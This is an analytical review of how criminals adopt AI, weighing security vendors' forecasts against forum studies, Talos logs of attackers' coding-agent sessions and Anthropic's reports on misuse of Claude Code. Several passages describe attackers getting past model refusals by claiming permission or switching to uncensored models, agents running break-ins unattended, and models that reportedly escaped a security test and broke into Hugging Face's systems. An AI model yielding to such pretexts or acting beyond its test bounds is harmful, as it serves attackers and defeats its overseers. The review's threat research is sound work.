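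In February 2026 he and Numaan Huq published two articles on how AI could help attackers research their victims, one starting from LinkedIn profiles and the other from holiday photographs. Both titles give the time needed to prepare a tailored attack as 30 minutes. This fits the 2020 report's prediction that labour-saving uses of AI would appeal to criminals, since researching each victim by hand is slow. But the 30 minutes is an estimate of what attackers can do, and criminals who already make money by sending identical messages to millions of people may not bother to tailor their attacks.

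Criminals also change how they work for reasons other than AI. In April, Sancho, Christopher Boyton and Bakuei Matsukawa described how tighter security was forcing gangs that steal passwords to adapt, according to TrendAI's summary. This is consistent with the three rules, because a criminal has reason to switch when the old method starts to earn less, even if the new one has not improved.

The rules are still in use despite the change of tone. In December 2025 Hilt and McArdle applied them to agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction, and expected its adoption to follow a "predictable evolutionary pattern". TrendAI's summary of the November 2026 article, *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*, contradicts the claim about "new original scams". It states that AI "has yet to create new cybercrime" and is making existing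 cybercrime faster, cheaper and easier to scale.

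## Forecasts of rapid change and the evidence on each side

Two months before Sancho and Ciancaglini called the outlook for 2026 incremental, their employer published a very different forecast. Trend Micro (2025) quoted Ryan Flores, who leads the forward-looking threat research team in which they both work, as predicting that 2026 would be the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry and became a fully automated one". Flores expected AI agents to find weaknesses, exploit them and make money from them without human input. The company also expected ransomware to select victims automatically and negotiate payment through "extortion bots".

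Hilt and McArdle explained the reasoning behind this kind of forecast in their December 2025 report *VibeCrime*. At present a criminal buys malware from one seller and stolen data from another, then has to put the pieces together and supervise them. Hilt and McArdle expect software to take over that work. One program would plan the attack, assign tasks to specialised agents and change the plan based on what they found.

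They built two prototypes. One sorts the files that a ransomware gang has stolen, a job that takes people weeks, and writes extortion letters to the victim company's executives. The other finds exposed security cameras, reads the licence plates of passing cars, looks up the owners in leaked data and writes to them about parking violations. Like the laboratory malware in the 2020 report, the prototypes show that a crime is possible, but not whether anyone will bother to commit it.

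The economic part of Hilt and McArdle's case is more persuasive. It builds on the 2020 report's point about the cost of staff in email scams. They argue that an AI system could hold millions of conversations at once, so frauds that used to lose money because of wages could become profitable. They accept the three rules of adoption and use them to predict a "nexus event", a sudden rush to a new technology when criminals' old methods are earning less and the new one meets all three rules. They compare this to the way cryptocurrency transformed ransomware. They think it could happen soon because ransomware is succeeding less often, but they acknowledge that most criminals are still experimenting with simple uses of AI.

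McArdle's view falls between those of Flores and Sancho. He expects agentic AI to have large effects, but in ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* he said the real risk was "not a sudden AI-fueled explosion of crime" but slow automation. This is hard to reconcile with a nexus event, unless criminals automate slowly until one leading gang shows that it is profitable and the rest quickly copy it. If so, the slow adoption of the past few years is a poor guide to future adoption. But Hilt and McArdle give no date for the nexus event, so a year without one would not be evidence against their forecast.

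### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

Others claimed the rapid change had already happened. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. They counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them to groups they considered "AI-enabled".

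Those 2,272 attacks are the combined total for eight groups, led by LockBit with 815. The researchers counted every attack by a group if they believed it used AI. If one LockBit member had used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, this method would have classified all 815 attacks as AI-driven. The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the researchers cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period they were counting.

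MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security experts ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that companies that investigate break-ins keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). His point is a good answer to the claim that AI drives the attacks, but it concerns how attackers get in. A gang that gets in with a stolen password may still use AI to write code or sort through files.

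Two of the paper's four authors worked for a security company, Safe Security. Security companies, including Trend Micro, sell protection against the threats they describe. Hilt and McArdle's summary of *VibeCrime* ends by recommending Trend Micro's product, Trend Vision One. Trend Micro quoted its vice-president of market strategy in its "tsunami" warning of December 2023. Hughes and colleagues note that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

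Alarm probably sells more software than caution, which is a reason to give Sancho and Ciancaglini's cautious findings more weight than their company's alarming ones. The same applies to a study by another vendor, Sophos. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found that many forum users were still sceptical of AI a year after the company's first study in November 2023, though attitudes had shifted slightly. But a company can also win customers by sounding more sensible than its competitors, so cautious findings don't prove that a vendor is disinterested.

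### How widely criminals use AI

Hughes and colleagues, who work at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, have no such product to sell, but they do have a point of view and dismiss the more extreme AI scenarios as science fiction. They searched a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it).

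That search produced the 97,895 threads described earlier. The close reading covered 300 threads chosen at random, another 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that an LLM had picked out as relevant to AI coding. The random threads were essential because the LLM's selection was full of long, detailed discussions of AI coding, and taken alone it would have given a badly misleading picture of what forum members were doing.

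AI had caught on mainly in businesses that already relied on automation and earned little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots, produce cheap e-books and help with romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. But Google's AI summaries were also taking visitors away from spam sites, and some romance scammers complained of losing victims to chatbots.

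The researchers found no serious malware for sale that had an LLM built in, and almost no discussion of using agents to run a criminal business. Their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic".

Like other forum studies, this one misses closed groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed crime elsewhere, somebody would by now be selling tools and tutorials on the forums. This is plausible for a technique that is easy to package, but a gang with a real advantage might prefer to keep its methods secret. People can also stop discussing a method because it works and they no longer need help. The researchers suggest this may be why discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined.

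In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, analysed logs from attackers' own computers of what they had typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs show what the attackers actually did with AI, including some things that hardly came up on the forums.

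A French-speaking operator, whom Talos judged to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The operator had a list of 9,180 computers to attack and collected data from 54. Another group's toolkit, Hephaestus, divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents and ran them unattended from start to finish. It succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia. But Biasini and his colleagues classed it as a security-testing tool, and they could not always tell whether the people using such tools were criminals or had been hired by the target.

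Other results were less impressive. One operator's AI helper tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. A bulk-email operator had AI build an entire sending system, but the AI then spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. A Turkish-speaking operator hijacked hundreds of computers to mine cryptocurrency and used AI to maintain servers, but the recovered conversations do not link AI to the mining software. Siegel and colleagues' method would have counted the mining case as an AI-driven crime.

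The Talos logs can't show how common AI use is among criminals. They come only from people who used AI, so they would look much the same whether 2% or 80% of criminals used it. They also over-represent careless people. Biasini and his colleagues write that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but they give no count over time.

Talos found that experienced attackers achieved far more with AI than novices, who could build things that technically worked but couldn't improve them. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found about beginners in the forum posts.

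The evidence from the forums and the Talos logs differs on how well safety limits work. On the forums, jailbreaks had become hard to find by the end of 2024 and usually lasted a week or less, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that the limits were working. In the Talos logs, refusals rarely stopped anyone for long, and attackers often got past them by claiming to have permission. The difference may arise because forum users often wanted a chatbot that would discuss anything illegal, while many of the people in the logs asked for work that a legitimate security tester might also need.

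Together, the studies suggest that many criminals use AI for ordinary jobs such as writing and coding, and that a few let it run much of an attack. They don't show how large either group is. The forum data ended in December 2025, eight months before Talos published, so some of the difference between the findings may reflect a real change in how criminals use AI.

### Whether spies show what criminals will do next

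In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for espionage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source hacking tools. Claude then ran the tools itself, deciding what to do next as it looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and took data. The group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

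The software that let Claude chain the techniques together was new. The individual techniques were not unusual, and although Anthropic counted 30 of them, some users it rated low-risk had used more. People who expect rapid change think ordinary crime will come to look like this, because once somebody has built such software, others can copy it without the same skill.

Ciancaglini and Sancho reply that state-backed groups have more money than ordinary criminals and pursue long-term goals and particular targets, while ordinary criminals take whatever opportunities they find. The researchers therefore conclude that the case doesn't necessarily show that ordinary criminals want such a system or could operate one.

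They are right that spies and criminals have different aims. A spy who needs documents from one ministry may spend months getting in, while a thief can move on to an easier victim. But agents can also help with opportunistic crime, as the React2Shell operator showed by targeting thousands of unrelated computers. The argument about means is weaker, because ordinary criminals had already used the same tool. ITPro reports that earlier in 2025 Anthropic had described criminals who used Claude Code to collect passwords and break into networks at 17 organisations, including health and emergency services.

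Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, how much Claude had helped, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise partly to less skilled users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, a kind of request that had earlier come largely from a small, high-risk group.

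Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may also reflect better detection. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a user could get a high score without completing an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network, while 560 used it to develop malware. People other than spies had therefore adopted the spies' methods, but most of the people Anthropic caught still used AI to prepare attacks rather than carry them out.

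### Cheaper and stronger models

In May 2024, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote for TrendAI that people could increasingly afford to train and adapt models, even on ordinary hardware, and that this made a successor to WormGPT more feasible.

Cheaper AI makes little difference to a gang that uses it to write phishing emails, because the emails already cost little to write. It makes even less difference to attackers who don't pay for AI, and some attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies.

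A lower price could matter greatly for the mass conversations that Hilt and McArdle describe. Suppose that an AI-run scam conversation costs US$1 and that one person in 10,000 pays US$2,000 (both figures are invented). Each success costs US$10,000, so the scam loses money. If the price per conversation falls to US$0.10, each success costs US$1,000 and the scam becomes profitable. Criminals could then adopt it quickly without becoming less cautious.

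Cheaper AI doesn't reduce the scammer's other difficulties. Potential victims become more suspicious as scams multiply, and the scammer still needs accounts to send messages from and a way to collect the money without getting caught. Hughes and colleagues regard this sort of dull administrative work as a key barrier to the growth of many criminal businesses.

Models have also become better at hacking. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview approaches the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the banned users in their study had access only to generally available models.

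Ordinary criminals probably gain more from exploiting known flaws than from finding new ones. They can read public reports of new flaws, as the React2Shell operator did, and attack whoever hasn't installed the fix. A model that quickly turns a published flaw into a working attack would leave companies less time to protect themselves.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Biasini and his colleagues argue that this shows AI can already carry out autonomous attacks and that only malicious intent is missing. But OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, and a criminal would also need access to such a model and a way to make money from it.

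Access to a compliant model may be the smaller problem for criminals. One Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model when the first one refused to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram. The new model complied, and in at least one case the operator's agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Ciancaglini and Sancho had judged downloadable uncensored models to be weaker than commercial ones, but a weaker model can still be good enough for a criminal's purposes.

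### Scoring the 12-to-24-month forecast

In the May 2024 report published by TrendAI, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that "truly disruptive attacks" were already possible but would probably not see widespread adoption for another 12 to 24 months, which meant between May 2025 and May 2026. They did not define "disruptive" or "widespread", and whether the forecast was right depends on both definitions.

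| What "disruptive" and "widespread" might mean | Before May 2025 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes familiar scams cheaper, and many sellers offer it | Already happening | Happening |
| AI carries out most of a break-in, and a large share of ordinary gangs use it | No good evidence | Some cases, but no good evidence of wide use |
| AI makes new kinds of crime possible, and they cause a large share of losses | No good evidence | No good evidence |

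On the first meaning, the forecast was wrong from the start. Criminals were already using machine translation, which the same report calls one of the most "disruptive" features for them. But Ciancaglini and Sancho probably had something closer to the other two meanings in mind, since they placed the "truly disruptive" attacks in the future and had begun by doubting the press's predictions of advanced AI malware.

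On those meanings, they were right that defenders had at least a year. If they also meant that such attacks would be widespread by May 2026, the public evidence suggests they were wrong. Hughes and colleagues found no major disruption up to the end of 2025, and few of the accounts Anthropic studied up to March 2026 used AI to move through a victim's network. Both studies could have missed a large, secretive gang, so this part of the score is less certain. The forecast was also fairly hard to get wrong, because it included the word "probably" and a year-long range.

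Flores made a riskier forecast, naming a single year and predicting full automation, and it looks less accurate. The unattended break-ins with Hephaestus come closest to what he described. Most of the operators whose logs Talos published in August 2026 still chose the goals themselves, and several had to keep telling the AI that something it had built was broken.
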